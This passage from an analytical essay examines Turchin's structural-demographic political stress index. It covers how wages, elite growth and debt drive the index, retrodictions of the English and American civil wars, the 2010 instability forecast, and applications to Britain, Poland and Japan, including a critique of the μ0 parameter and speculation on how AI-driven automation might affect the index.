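| Wage falls | 0.8 | 0.02 | 30 | 0.140 | 0.00067 | 0.8 | 1.04 |
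| Elite also grows | 0.8 | 0.03 | 20 | 0.140 | 0.00150 | 0.8 | 2.34 |

In this example, as in the formula generally, the index depends mainly on the growth of the elite. The fall in wages raises MMP by 25 per cent but Ψ by only 4 per cent. The money workers lose goes to the elite, whose members then have less reason to fight each other, so EMP falls by 17 per cent and cancels most of the increase. If the elite also grows by half, Ψ reaches about 2.3 times its starting value. The elite's growth contributes a factor of 2.25 (1.5 squared) and the fall in wages a factor of only 1.04.

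The wage has so little direct effect here partly because the example starts at the wage where Ψ is lowest. With e fixed, Ψ is proportional to 1/[w(1 − λw)], which reaches its minimum at w = 1/(2λ), or exactly 1 when λ is 0.5. Raising the wage to 1.2 would also increase Ψ by 4 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that good pay calms a society. Larger falls have more effect. At w = 0.5 the index is a third above its starting value, and at w = 0.2 it is 2.8 times that value, even if the elite has not grown.

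The wage also affects the index slowly, by changing the number of elites. With μ0 = 0.002 and w0 = 1, a wage of 0.8 adds 0.0005 to e each year, so the elite takes twenty years to grow from 2 to 3 per cent of the population. In Turchin's model of the twentieth-century United States, relative wages likewise start to fall about two decades before the elite's share of the population starts to rise. If AI cut relative wages by a fifth in a couple of years, Ψ would barely change at first.

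The example also shows that the American index depends heavily on one data series, the relative wage, which enters MMP directly and EMP through both e and ε. An error in the wage data therefore affects two of the three components, so agreement between them is weak evidence that both are right.

### Multiplying or adding

Turchin explains in a footnote that multiplying the components gives them equal weight. Ideally, he would raise each one to a power that reflected its importance, as economists do with labour and capital in a production function, but he has no theory or evidence for choosing the powers. He expects the choice of powers to make little difference because the components tend to rise together, though with some delay between them.

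Multiplication also means that the researcher doesn't have to put the components on a common scale first. If MMP doubles, Ψ doubles, whatever scale the researcher uses for wages or debt. In a sum without a common scale, the component with the largest numbers would dominate. If each component in the example starts at 1 and Ψ is their average instead of their product, the fall in wages and the growth of the elite raise Ψ by 38 per cent in total instead of 134 per cent.

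Multiplying the components also has a substantive basis in Goldstone's account, in which a full political crisis occurs only when popular anger, elite competition and fiscal trouble coincide. A product captures some of this, because a very low value for one component keeps the whole index low. A government that halved its debt, perhaps with taxes from AI companies, could cancel a doubling of MMP.

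The best formula depends on the outcome being forecast. Goldstone reports that in modern Britain, MMP alone was a fairly good predictor of strikes, protests and riots, but wider political turmoil came when several components were high. A researcher forecasting protests might therefore use MMP alone or give it a higher power. In the example, MMP rises by 25 per cent and then stays there while the elite grows, so a researcher using MMP alone would expect a moderate increase in protest, while one using Ψ would expect far greater danger.

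### Choosing the wage

Turchin's long American series uses the pay of production workers because median wage figures go back only a few decades. More recently, *The Structural-Demographic State of Japan III* (Turchin, 2026) divides the median wage by GDP per person. The median seems better for studying AI, since a series on production workers could miss a fall in the pay of office staff. An average wage would be worse, because the highest salaries pull it up.

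The scale of the wage also matters, even though only relative changes in Ψ have meaning. Some researchers convert w into an index that equals 1 in a base year, while others use the actual ratio of wages to GDP per person, which might be 0.6. A 20 per cent fall in w raises MMP by 25 per cent on either scale, but EMP contains 1 − λw, which depends on the level of w. With e fixed, a fall from 1 to 0.8 raises Ψ by 4 per cent, while a fall from 0.6 to 0.48 raises it by 15 per cent. The user therefore has to choose one scale and set w0 to match.

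Wages also describe only people who have jobs. Suppose that AI eliminates half of all jobs while GDP and the wages of the remaining workers stay the same. The relative wage does not change, so neither does MMP. But λ falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so the formula counts the lost wages as elite income, and both EMP and Ψ fall by a third. By this calculation, mass unemployment would make the country more stable. Turchin assumes that λ varies little, which is more reasonable for a century of ordinary recessions than for rapid automation. He also expects a surplus of workers to push wages down after a few years, which would eventually raise the index.

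In societies where few people work for wages, researchers need a different measure. *CRISES AVERTED* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) mentions a historical case in which access to farmland was more useful. Such substitutions let the theory cover more cases, but they also give researchers some freedom to choose whichever measure fits. Turchin and Hoyer (2023, *Empirically Testing and Refining Structural Demographic Theory*) want others to apply the approach to as many societies as possible and expect it to fail in many ways. Orlandi and Turchin (2025, *A Structural-Demographic Analysis of Japan*) have projected an index for Japan to 2050 and plan to check it after ten years. That check will be more informative than fitting another past crisis.

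### Deciding who belongs to the elite

Because the formula squares e, the definition of the elite can change the result more than any other choice. Turchin's equations make the American elite's share of the population roughly triple after 1980. Between 1983 and 2007, the proportion of households worth more than $1 million, in constant 1995 dollars, rose from 2.9 to 6.3 per cent, and the proportion worth more than $5 million rose from 0.29 to 1.26 per cent. Turchin notes that his threefold increase is between the growth of these two groups. But if the relative wage were constant, defining the elite by the $1 million threshold would multiply EMP by about 4.7, and using the $5 million threshold would multiply it by about 19.

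Stachowiak and Pasek counted the Polish elite from labour statistics instead. They included managers, senior officials, doctors, lawyers, academics and financial experts, and added a tenth of several other groups, such as engineers, IT specialists, journalists and artists. They admit that these choices are somewhat arbitrary, though their totals came close to those of a Polish sociologist who had used a different method. The same statistics included elite salaries, so they did not have to assume that elites receive all the income that workers do not. Their count differed greatly from what Turchin's equations gave for Poland.

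Neither approach measures the people whom AI seems most likely to frustrate. Law graduates who cannot find good jobs are aspirants, and a count of rich households or practising lawyers leaves them out. In Turchin's equation, e rises when low wages make it easier to get rich, so AI could block the careers of thousands of graduates without raising e. Average elite income (ε) can also mislead because, as Turchin acknowledges, a few people may take a growing share of elite income while many others fall behind. If AI made a handful of owners very rich and ruined most lawyers, ε could rise and EMP could fall. Someone applying the index to AI would do better to directly count aspirants and the posts open to them.

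### What the index leaves out

Turchin and Korotayev list several foreign influences that have no term in Ψ. A powerful neighbour might stir up a revolt, world food prices might jump, or a successful revolution in a similar country might inspire imitators. Ψ also has no term for emigration. After 2004, young Poles unhappy with their prospects could leave for other parts of the European Union, which may have relieved pressure at home.

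The formula also omits ideology, although Turchin's description of the theory includes radical ideas and norms of cooperation. The only attitude it includes is distrust of the government. Stachowiak and Pasek note that their index did not register Poland's growing political polarization or its mass protests over abortion law, which had little to do with wages or debt.

The index has no term for repression either. Two governments with the same debt and level of distrust have the same SFD, even if one can arrest every organiser before a protest begins. Repression can also distort the data, because people may be afraid to tell a pollster what they think. Stachowiak and Pasek had no reliable polls from communist Poland, so they had to drop distrust from their long-run index. Hoyer and colleagues write that the theory was not designed to explain how a state responds to pressure, and some of the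 states they studied avoided a worse crisis partly by suppressing dissent.

Finally, every actor in the formula is human. AI systems could run companies, advise ministers and command police drones without directly changing any of the eight inputs. Their output would add to GDP, which would lower the relative wage if pay did not keep up and make existing debt smaller relative to GDP. Because the formula divides all income that workers do not receive among human elites, it would count income that AI-run companies kept and reinvested as elite income. The human elite would therefore appear richer and less prone to conflict, even if it no longer controlled that money.

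## Checking the models against past crises

A rise in Ψ is alarming only if earlier rises came before real crises. Researchers check this by retrodiction, which means using a model to reproduce events that happened before they built it. This is a weaker test than forecasting because researchers already know the outcome and can adjust the model to match it.

### England before 1640

Goldstone first wanted to study population growth and revolution across history, but his dissertation committee rejected the plan, partly because it doubted that adequate population figures existed. He narrowed the project to England, where researchers at Cambridge had reconstructed the population from a national sample of parish registers. He combined their figures with data on prices, wages, urban growth, age structure, university enrolment, movement into and out of the elite, and royal finances. The data on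 the elite and the Crown covered about a century on either side of the English Revolution.

He then showed statistically that these series moved together as the theory proposes. These links are evidence for the theory's causal claims, which a well-timed peak in the index alone would not be.

Goldstone's 2017 account puts the peak in stress between 1640 and 1660. In an earlier reply to the historian Lawrence Stone in The New York Review of Books, he put it in the 1630s. Stress then stayed high in the 1640s, eased somewhat in the 1650s, rose again in the 1660s and fell to minimal levels by the 1680s. In both accounts, stress was high when the Crown's authority broke down, but a peak in the 1630s would be better evidence that stress contributed to the breakdown. War disrupts trade and empties treasuries, so a peak during the fighting could partly be a result of the crisis.

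The more detailed account also includes two decades that fit the index poorly. Stress was high in the 1660s, but the monarchy had just returned and no new civil war followed. In 1688, after a decade of minimal stress, part of the English elite helped a Dutch prince replace their king. A defender of the index could plausibly argue that people in the 1660s were tired of war and that 1688 was a quick change of ruler with little popular revolt in England, but neither explanation comes from the index.

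Other historians explained the revolution by religion, constitutional principle or the quarrel between king and Parliament over money. Goldstone objects that supporters of the two sides came from the same regions and classes, and often the same families. The rebels also ranged from Scottish Presbyterians angry about a prayer book to farmers in the Lincolnshire Fens. He thinks competition for advancement explains such divisions better than belief does. This evidence shows that religion was not a sufficient cause, but religion could still have decided who fought whom. Roger Schofield, an expert on Tudor finance, also disputed Goldstone's account of inflation and state finances in the sixteenth century, when the pressure was supposed to be building.

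The biggest limitation is that Goldstone developed the index on the English case, so its success there shows that it can describe a revolution but not that it works for other countries. He then read regional histories of France and found that the index also gave the right timing for the revolution of 1789. It was right about the timing of the European revolutions of 1830 and 1848 too, although the economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie objected to his treatment of Germany. For China and the Ottoman Empire, he claims only that the theory explains the upheavals, not that the index gives their timing.

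The nineteenth-century cases somewhat support including state finances. Population growth was again squeezing workers and dividing elites, but the revolutions of that century destroyed fewer states. Goldstone attributes this to the stronger finances of European monarchies, which an index based only on popular anger would not measure.

### The United States before the Civil War

Goldstone took his inputs from historical records. Turchin, in his model of the United States before 1861, instead uses equations to generate most of them. The model covers Massachusetts, Connecticut, New York and New Jersey, and starts in 1790 with a mostly rural population. As farmland fills up, people born in the countryside move to the cities. From about 1820 the urban population grows faster than the demand for labour, and the relative wage, which had been rising, starts to fall. The formula is

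w = a × (D / N)^β

where D is the demand for labour, N is the urban population, a is a constant and β is 0.5. If the urban population doubles while demand stays the same, the relative wage falls by 29 per cent.

Low wages then help successful artisans become manufacturers and enter the elite. The elite starts at 1 per cent of the urban population, shrinks slightly in the 1830s, and reaches 2 per cent by 1860 and 3 per cent by 1870. (Turchin's text at one point calls this a share of the general population, but his graph uses the urban population.) Because the cities are also growing quickly, the number of elites roughly triples every decade after 1840. Their average income rises at first, then falls as more people share the profits.

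| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Natural growth of rural population | 2.5% a year | American growth slowed from 3% to 2% between 1780 and 1860 |
| Maximum rural population | 3.5 million | The level at which it stopped growing after 1850 |
| Natural growth of urban population | 1.5% a year | Cities had more deaths and fewer births |
| Growth in demand for labour | 3% a year | Chosen from a range consistent with the observed fall in relative wages |
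| Elite share of urban population in 1790 | 1% | Assumed |
| Relative wage at which net entry to the elite stops (w0) | 1 | Assumed |
| Speed of entry to the elite (μ0) | 0.002 | Assumed |

Turchin took the youth share and the number of government posts from real data. He held the state component constant because the federal government was small and had no fiscal crisis. The resulting index falls slowly to a minimum around 1830, starts to rise after 1840 and climbs very steeply in the 1850s. Deaths from political violence also rose before the Civil War. *A Dynamic Analysis of American Socio-Political History* (Richerson, 2017), a largely favourable review of Turchin's later book on the United States, notes that the violence followed the index by about ten years.

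The state component stays constant, which is a problem for Goldstone's view that a full crisis needs all three pressures at once. The Civil War, the bloodiest crisis in American history, happened without fiscal trouble.

Leaving out the South is a more serious problem. Turchin does so because, he argues, the main pressures arose in the North while the South "played more a defensive role". But the war began after Southern states seceded, and the model omits slavery, which the two sections had been fighting over for years. Turchin's general framework includes a version of the wage equation for slave economies, in which owners decide how much slaves consume, but he did not apply it here. The model may help to explain why Northern manufacturers challenged the planters who had dominated the federal government. However, it would have produced the same curve if the manufacturers had fought their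 own workers in New York instead, so it does not explain why the war was between North and South.

### What a good fit proves

A match between a model and history is weaker evidence for the model if the modeller used the outcome to set the parameters. Turchin used what happened after 1850 to set his model's limit on rural population, and he based the growth in labour demand partly on the fall in wages that the model is meant to reproduce. He acknowledges that the populations in the model match the real ones partly for this reason, and calls the comparison "just a check".

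If labour demand grew by 3.5 per cent a year instead of 3, the relative wage in 1860 would be 19 per cent higher, and at 2.5 per cent it would be 16 per cent lower. The effect on Ψ would be larger, because the wage also determines how fast the elite grows. Turchin considered this range reasonable, so the general shape of his curve is more reliable than its steepness.

With enough adjustable parameters, a model can match even the random variation in its data. Richerson warns that this problem, called overfitting, makes a model worse at predicting new data. The usual safeguard is to set the parameters using one part of the record and test the model on another.

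Turchin's analysis of American wages from 1927 to 2012 includes both a match that he built into the model and one that he did not. GDP per person alone explained 73 per cent of the variation in real wages. Adding the balance of labour supply and demand raised this to 93 per cent, and adding the minimum wage, which he uses to represent attitudes towards workers, raised it to 98 per cent. He then delayed wages by five years in the model so that their growth would stop at the right date in the late 1970s. As he says, the match at that date is therefore no surprise. But the delayed model also followed the smaller rises and falls of the next three decades, which he had not set it to match. This second match is better evidence for the model than the first, though it supports his account of wages rather than of civil war.

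The same test is harder to apply to the crises themselves because there are so few. Richerson points out that the United States has completed only one long cycle of calm and discord under industrial conditions. Other industrial countries could supply more cases, but many of them went through the same world wars and Depression. If unrest rose and fell together in all of them, those shocks could have been the cause rather than a cycle.

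Comparing the model with a simpler one is also useful. Urban population was growing rapidly before the Civil War, so a graph of it would climb steeply in the 1850s, as Turchin's index does. His index does better in one respect, because it falls in the calmer years before 1830. The curve keeps rising after 1860, but he disregards this part because the war transformed American society and ended the conditions he had assumed. That is reasonable, but it excludes a part of the curve that could have counted against the model.

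For early modern Europe, the full index has to improve on population growth alone. Goldstone found a close match between population growth and revolution, so a historian might identify most of the dangerous decades without data on wages, elites or royal debt. The full index may do better by showing why some states survived, but Goldstone's account does not formally compare it with population growth alone.

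Richerson agrees that Turchin relies on comparing graphs by eye instead of testing his model against others, but defends him on the grounds that no developed rivals existed. Richerson suggests one, based on the economist Thomas Piketty's work, in which elite wealth grows steadily except when random shocks interrupt it. He also notes that Turchin's book draws on several separate kinds of evidence. Adjusting an equation cannot make such evidence agree. For example, average height fell along with wages, and before the Civil War Americans increasingly named new counties after local figures instead of national ones, a sign of weakening national unity.

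Turchin defends his simple equations by arguing that a model with every interaction in the theory would need many more arbitrary choices, and that a small change in one of them could transform the result. This is a good argument against a larger model, but it does not show that his small one contains the right variables.

### Comparing many crises

The growing list of case studies that support the theory means little without a count of its failures. Hoyer and colleagues, in their study of averted crises, cite eleven earlier works on subjects that include the late Roman Empire, Qing China and modern Britain. But researchers tend to study societies that had famous crises, and anyone who looks back from a civil war will probably find unhappy workers, quarrelling elites or a government short of money.

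A fair test must also include periods without a crisis. Suppose a researcher examines 100 decades with a crisis and 400 without one, and Ψ is high in 90 of the crisis decades. The index then "retrodicts" 90 per cent of crises, however often it is high in the calm decades. If it is high in 40 calm decades, 69 per cent of the decades with a high Ψ have a crisis. If it is high in 200 calm decades, only 31 per cent do.

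Goldstone did look at calm periods, but for them he mainly reports population growth rather than the full index. In the best-known difficult case, Britain after 1832, social conflict declined even though the population kept growing and jobs and elite posts could not have kept up. Goldstone originally credited Britain's early industrialization, and has since added emigration to his explanation. Hoyer and colleagues think emigration can be only part of the answer, because Ireland had both a higher emigration rate and more political violence than England.

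*All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025; preprint February 2024) is the largest comparison so far. Their database describes 168 crises from prehistoric to post-industrial times, chosen from many regions to avoid relying on a few famous examples. They measure a crisis's severity by counting how many of 15 possible consequences, such as civil war or an epidemic, occurred.

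Hoyer, Holder and colleagues conclude that there is no typical crisis. Sixteenth-century France is at one extreme. Religious war, famine and disease killed more than three million people there, an assassin killed the king, and the ruling dynasty fell. Cases such as a succession dispute among the Inka in the late fifteenth century are at the other extreme, and hardly affected life outside the ruling families. The consequences were uncorrelated, so knowing that a society suffered one would not help a historian guess which others it suffered.

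Hoyer, Francois and colleagues (2026) summarize the same research more darkly, reporting that the vast majority of crises led to mass death, failed institutions, civil war or collapse. Both descriptions can be true, because most crises could be severe in different ways. But the database contains only crises, so it cannot be used to estimate how often high pressure passes without one. It also does not test Ψ directly. Hoyer and colleagues leave calculating the index for a large number of societies to future work, and warn that the necessary data are often missing or hard to obtain.

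### Crises that ended in reform

The most useful cases for judging the theory's limits are those in which pressure rose but disaster did not follow. Hoyer and colleagues chose four of them: Rome from 494 to 287 BCE, England from 1819 to 1838, Russia from 1855 to 1881 and the United States from 1914 to 1939. (The abstract puts the American case around the turn of the twenty-first century, but this is a slip.)

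Rome's population more than tripled while the patricians kept the best land and offices. After repeated protests, the patricians cancelled debts, ended debt bondage and gave ordinary citizens their own representatives. English politicians extended the vote in 1832, then expanded welfare and labour protection over the following decades. Tsar Alexander II freed the serfs, though he made them compensate their former owners. American governments introduced an income tax, restricted immigration and eventually protected the right to join a union.

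Hoyer and colleagues attribute much of the difference to elites who recognized the danger and gave up some of their advantages. Some American industrialists did so after violent strikes. John D. Rockefeller Jr, for example, began to promote elected worker representatives after the bloody conflict at Colorado coal mines he part-owned. Hoyer and colleagues argue that reform works best early, while the state still has money and elites can still cooperate. However, elites also gain most from the existing arrangements at that stage.

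A simpler explanation is that these societies were under less pressure. Hoyer and colleagues write that all three pressures were growing in each society, but their case histories support this less clearly. They find little sign of fiscal distress in Rome, where the evidence is poor, and only a minor role for it in England. American relative wages had started to rise in the first years of the twentieth century, before the crisis period they study. They accept that lower pressure might explain the mild outcomes. If so, Ψ might also have been lower and reform would deserve less credit, but testing this would require a full index for each case.

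The choice of dates also affects which crises count as averted. The English case ends in 1838, although there were strikes across the country in 1842 and riots in 1848. Russian radicals assassinated Alexander II in 1881, and revolution ended the monarchy in 1917. Hoyer and colleagues concede that Russia's reforms may only have delayed the crisis. They also describe a less hopeful interpretation of all four cases, in which conquest supplied new resources and foreign enemies gave rulers a reason to keep the public loyal.

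The Roman elite made concessions partly because it needed ordinary people to fight and produce food. AI could remove that reason for reform, so these cases may make a peaceful outcome to an AI-driven crisis look more likely than it is.

Hoyer and colleagues doubt that index data alone, even a full set, could explain the form and severity of past crises. The historical record supports a narrower use of Ψ, as a sign that pressure is building, though even that evidence comes mostly from societies that did have a crisis. Goldstone's index gave the right timing for both the French Revolution and the campaign that produced Britain's Reform Act of 1832. A similar rise in the 2030s would be a reason to expect serious political conflict, but we couldn't tell from it whether the conflict would lead to a revolution or a new voting law.

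## Checking forecasts and tests in new countries

Structural-demographic theory has one well-known forecast old enough to check, which is a stronger test of the theory than any retrodiction. In a 2010 letter to *Nature*, Turchin predicted that politics in the United States and Western Europe would become less stable over the next decade. Researchers have also applied his approach to Britain, Poland and Japan, which could expose failures that a test on the United States would miss.

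### The 2010 forecast

Turchin's forecast went against the trend. By 2010, violent unrest in the large Western countries had been declining for 25 to 40 years, and the psychologist Steven Pinker was about to publish *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, which argued that violence was falling in both the long and the short run. Turchin later explained that he expected a reversal in the United States because demand for labour had stagnated since 2000, the supply of workers was still growing, and the number of Americans in their twenties would not peak until 2017 or 2018. He therefore expected relative wages to keep falling and the elite to keep growing unless politicians intervened, for instance by sharply raising the minimum wage.

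Turchin and Korotayev checked the forecast against the Cross-National Time-Series Data Archive, which counts political events in more than 200 countries. They used riots and anti-government demonstrations, two of its eight categories of domestic conflict. The archive defines an anti-government demonstration as a peaceful gathering of at least 100 people whose main purpose is to oppose the government or its policies. They left out purges, revolutions and major government crises because these are too rare in rich democracies to show a trend.

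Their data run to 2018. Both categories rose tenfold in the United States. Britain's pattern was very similar, with numbers falling very low before 2010 and then rising sharply. Unrest also rose in France, Italy and Spain, although nobody had built a model for those countries. Earlier waves had reached the five countries at different times, which makes the simultaneous rise after 2010 more striking.

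Turchin and Korotayev conclude that the forecast was accurate. It was right about the direction, and extending the previous trend would have given the wrong answer. But the letter didn't specify how large the rise would be or which data should be used to test the forecast, so a much smaller increase would also have counted as a success. Turchin and Korotayev chose their two categories when the decade was almost over. The detailed American model appeared only in 2013, and its index already included data for 2011.

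They did compare their event counts with a separate database of American political violence, and the two showed similar broad trends. But the comparison ends in 2010, just before the rise they use to confirm the forecast.

The kind of unrest also changed. Riots dominated the American wave of the 1960s, and in Britain in the early 1980s they were about twice as frequent as demonstrations. In the 2010s, demonstrations far outnumbered riots in both countries. Turchin's theory is meant to explain political violence, including civil war. A count made up mostly of peaceful marches measures that poorly, so the rise in riots is better evidence for the theory.

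### Other explanations for the unrest

The fifty-year cycle also pointed to unrest around 2020, without any data on wages or elites. Turchin and Korotayev warn against counting the years since the last outbreak and recommend measuring the pressures instead, but here both methods gave the same date.

The 1960s can help separate them. Ortmans, Mazzeo and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability in the United Kingdom after 1960*, point out that Turchin's American index does not reproduce the dramatic rise in unrest during that decade or its decline after 1968. Turchin could attribute that wave to the fifty-year cycle, which he keeps outside the index. But if the cycle can produce a large wave when the index is low, it may also have produced much of the next one. Since 1958, when the full American index begins, the country has had two large waves of unrest,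 and the index rose before only one of them.

Unrest also rose across much of the world. According to Ortmans and colleagues, the Arab countries accounted for 61 per cent of the global increase in demonstrations in 2011, and the rich Western countries for 21 per cent. Over the next few years, protest declined in the Arab world while the global total kept rising. They think that free-market policies had built up pressure in many countries and that the Arab uprisings triggered the unrest.

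A shared shock could equally have caused a worldwide wave of unrest. The financial crisis of 2008 brought unemployment and spending cuts to many countries at once, and social media made it easier to copy protests seen abroad. Turchin and Korotayev admit that modern countries are too closely connected to count as independent cases. The five Western countries may therefore provide little more evidence than one. A better test would check whether unrest grew more in countries that had a high Ψ in 2010 than in those that had a low one.

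### After 2020

Turchin and Korotayev finished their analysis in January 2020 and added a postscript after the pandemic began and a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd. They had not predicted the pandemic, but they thought it would worsen popular distress and reduce trust in government. They describe Floyd's death as a trigger and expected more triggers to follow, because none of the underlying pressures had reversed. They add that past periods of heightened instability lasted a median of 10 to 15 years.

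This roughly limits how long the forecast applies, depending on when the crisis started. A typical crisis would end between 2021 and 2026 if it started in 2011, or between 2030 and 2035 if it started in 2020. Turchin and Korotayev do not specify a starting year, so a calm America in 2027 would be hard to count as evidence for or against their forecast.

Political violence has continued. Supporters of Donald Trump stormed the Capitol in January 2021, a gunman wounded Trump in July 2024, and another killed the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. France had severe riots in 2023 and England in 2024. These events fit the expectation of lasting turbulence, but without a systematic count, they cannot show whether unrest is more or less common now than in 2018.

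The theory has entered public debate in France. *Work on Structural-Demographic Theory*, a page on Peter Turchin's website, lists an October 2026 editorial in Le Point that uses his ideas to explain violence in Paris. Ten days later, Le Monde published an investigation into the idea of elite overproduction, which included sociologists' objections that the idea misses why young people are angry. Neither article adds to the theory's record as a forecasting tool, because commentators were explaining violence that had already happened.

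### The British model

Ortmans and colleagues calculated Ψ for Britain from 1960 to 2015. Turchin and Korotayev count this as a second accurate prediction, but the study came out in 2017 and its data already included the unrest of the early 2010s, so for those years it is a retrodiction.

The British index rises before the wave of the 2010s. Part of the rise comes from public debt, which grew from 36 per cent of GDP in 2007 to 61 per cent in 2009 and 86 per cent in 2016, as the government rescued banks and tax revenue fell. All else equal, the full increase would multiply Ψ by 2.4. A financial crisis can also cause protest directly. In 2011, for example, about a quarter of a million people marched in London against the spending cuts that followed the 2008 crash. The index may therefore reflect the crash as much as any pressure that had built up over decades.

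Britain has no annual survey of trust in government that goes back far enough, so Ortmans and colleagues used turnout at general elections instead. They cite a study of 22 European democracies in which countries with higher trust also had higher turnout. This comparison between countries does not establish that a fall in turnout within one country means a fall in trust. Voters may also stay at home because they are content or because the result looks certain.

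Their treatment of the elite is also confusing. In Turchin's equation, low relative wages help more people climb into the elite. Ortmans and colleagues say in one place that people are less likely to rise when their pay falls behind GDP, and in another that falling pay increases the number of elites.

The index does much worse for the years before 2000. It would not have predicted the large increase in British unrest in the 1970s and 1980s, or the calm of the 1990s and early 2000s. Mass mobilization potential (MMP) alone does better. It rose until the late 1980s, fell for more than a decade from 1989, and then rose again, and unrest changed direction about three or four years after each turn.

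Ortmans and colleagues then gave each component its own weight:

Ψ = MMP^α × EMP^β × SFD^γ

The index followed British unrest much more closely with α = 3, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2. With these weights, doubling mass mobilization potential (MMP) multiplies Ψ by 8, while doubling elite mobilization potential (EMP) multiplies it by only 1.4 and doubling state fiscal distress (SFD) by 1.15. This fits poorly with Turchin and Korotayev's view that competition within the elite is the most important driver of instability. But Ortmans and colleagues chose the weights to match a single country over 55 years and did not test them elsewhere.

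The choice of weights matters a great deal for AI. In the earlier worked example, a 20 per cent fall in the relative wage raised Ψ by 4 per cent as long as the elite did not grow. With the British weights, the same fall raises Ψ by 78 per cent. Switching from Turchin's equal weights to the British ones would therefore shift a researcher's main worry from surplus elites, such as lawyers, to ordinary pay.

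### Poland and the fall of communism

At first sight, the index seems to fit Poland well. Stachowiak and Pasek calculated it from 1950 onwards, and it rises steeply in the 1970s and 1980s and peaks as the communist government falls. Turchin designed his equations with the United States in mind, so a match in a planned economy is unexpected.

The components make the match less convincing. MMP hardly changes over the period, while debt rises tenfold and EMP rises almost 200-fold. By this index, the end of Polish communism therefore came almost entirely from the elite and the debt, although the trade union Solidarity was one of the largest mass movements in European history. Poland's political stress, as the index measures it, is also about 600 times higher today than in 1950. Stachowiak and Pasek reject both conclusions. They note that the index follows the national debt very closely, and they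 had to piece together the debt figures from several conflicting sources.

Turchin's equation gave implausible figures for the size of Poland's elite. It put 93 per cent of Poles in the elite around 1990. When Stachowiak and Pasek shifted the curve down to match the present, the elite's past size became negative. They had similar trouble with the more reliable data from recent decades. If the elite was 10 per cent of the population in 1990, the equation puts it at 2 per cent by 2020. When they instead matched the curve to their own count of the elite in 1998, it fell below zero by 2020.

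Stachowiak and Pasek also doubt that the mechanism could have worked in communist Poland. An American artisan could profit from cheap labour by opening a factory, but a Polish worker in a state-owned plant could not. The money that workers did not receive went to the state, to the Soviet Union through unequal trade, or to waste. They suggest treating the variable e as resentment that builds up over years of disappointing pay, instead of as the size of the elite. This suits Poland better, but it would require a new formula for elite income, because the current one divides the country's surplus by e, which makes no sense if e measures resentment.

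Poland's Ψ for recent years is too low to suggest serious unrest, whether the elite is simulated or counted. Yet the country had mass protests over abortion law, and voters removed the government in October 2023. Stachowiak and Pasek suggest that Ψ stayed low because the conflict remained within the law. That is a reasonable defence of an index of revolution and civil war, but it undermines the claim that Ψ successfully forecast unrest in the United States, because peaceful marches there should then not count as evidence for the forecast.

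### The dispute over μ0

Stachowiak and Pasek blame some of these results on μ0, the parameter that controls how fast the elite grows. They adopt Turchin's value of 0.1 for Poland but complain that he gives little reason for using 0.002 elsewhere in his 2013 article. Most of the difference between the two values comes from a change of units.

In the model of the northern states before the Civil War, e is a true share of the urban population. In the twentieth-century model it is neither a percentage nor a fraction. Turchin plots it there as an index whose average for 1927–40 equals 1. To compare the two, add up the equation for the elite over time:

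e(t) = e(0) + μ0 × S

where e(0) is the starting value and S is the running total of (w0 − w)/w. Dividing by e(0) gives the elite's size relative to its start:

e(t)/e(0) = 1 + (μ0/e(0)) × S

So for a given history of wages, the proportional growth of the elite depends on μ0 divided by the starting value, not on μ0 alone.

| Model | What e measures | Starting value | μ0 | μ0 ÷ starting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
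| Northern United States, from 1790 | Share of urban population | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| United States, 1927–2012 | Index, 1927–40 average = 1 | About 1 | 0.1 | About 0.1 |
| Poland, 1990–2020 | Share of total population | 0.10 | 0.1 | 1 |

Turchin's two values therefore differ in effect by a factor of about two. Stachowiak and Pasek measured the elite as a share but used the μ0 meant for an index, which made the Polish elite respond about ten times as strongly as the elite in Turchin's twentieth-century model.

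Turchin does not state that he ran the equation on the index, but his results make it unlikely that he ran it on a share and rescaled the result afterwards. The elite roughly triples after 1980 in his model. If it rose from 0.5 to 1.5 on the index in thirty years, μ0 = 0.1 would require an average relative wage of about 0.75, which is plausible. If e were a share, the same wages would raise it by 100 percentage points.

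Correcting the units removes most of the absurdity. With μ0 = 0.01 instead of 0.1, the same wages would shrink the Polish elite from 10 to 9.2 per cent between 1990 and 2020, rather than to 2 per cent. If the elite in the long simulation started at 7 per cent, for example, it would rise by 8.6 percentage points instead of 86, and peak at about 16 per cent instead of 93.

The correction also removes much of Turchin's success. In that example, the growth of the elite would raise EMP about fivefold instead of 200-fold, so the peak around 1989 would be far lower and would depend more on debt than on the elite.

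Other criticisms by Stachowiak and Pasek still hold. Nothing in the equation keeps e between 0 and 1, and a small error in w0 still adds up over the decades. The meaning of w0 also changes between countries. Turchin scales the twentieth-century American wage so that 1 is its pre-war average, whereas in the Polish data 1 means that the average wage equals GDP per person. There is no reason for movement into the elite to stop at the same number in both. Their complaint about poor documentation is also fair, since two careful researchers used the published values and got an impossible result.

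### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

Turchin and Korotayev consider ten years about the shortest useful period for testing slow pressures, so the theory can build up a record of forecasts only slowly. The next result should come around 2035, ten years after Orlandi and Turchin published their projection for Japan in September 2025. They calculate the index from the 1990s to the present and project it to 2050 under several scenarios, some of which include government action to reduce the pressures. They also plan to compare the causes proposed by structural-demographic theory with those proposed by other theories, which the assessment of the American forecast did not do.

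Japan is a good choice because its public debt is more than twice its GDP, yet it has had very little unrest for decades. A model in which debt is a source of danger must be consistent with that calm. But using several scenarios could make the result harder to judge. If stress rises in one scenario and falls in another, Orlandi and Turchin will need a clear rule for deciding which set of policies Japan followed.

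Oxford researchers Zeng, Blank and Schroeder (2025) offer a rival forecast in *Using AI to model future societal instability*. They expect governments to run short of money for pensions and health care, and they leave out elite overproduction. Working-age people pay most of the taxes that support the old, so as their share of the population falls, revenue weakens while spending needs rise. Continued borrowing adds interest payments to that spending.

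Zeng and colleagues compare the United States, Sweden, India and China. United Nations projections show China's working-age share falling by about 15 percentage points from its 2010 peak to 2050. The decline is at most about 4 points in the United States and about 2 in Sweden and India. For 2029 to 2050, Zeng and colleagues forecast a fiscal crisis in China, a probable need for higher taxes in India, and stability in Sweden. They expect the United States to remain stable too, provided its politicians can agree on how to pay for pensions, and they note that foreign demand for dollars makes American deficits easier to finance.

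The crisis they predict for China comes from their reasoning about ageing, not from their budget projections. They project the ratio of government revenue to spending by extending the last three years of data in a straight line. Those years were fairly stable, so the lines are nearly flat, even for China.

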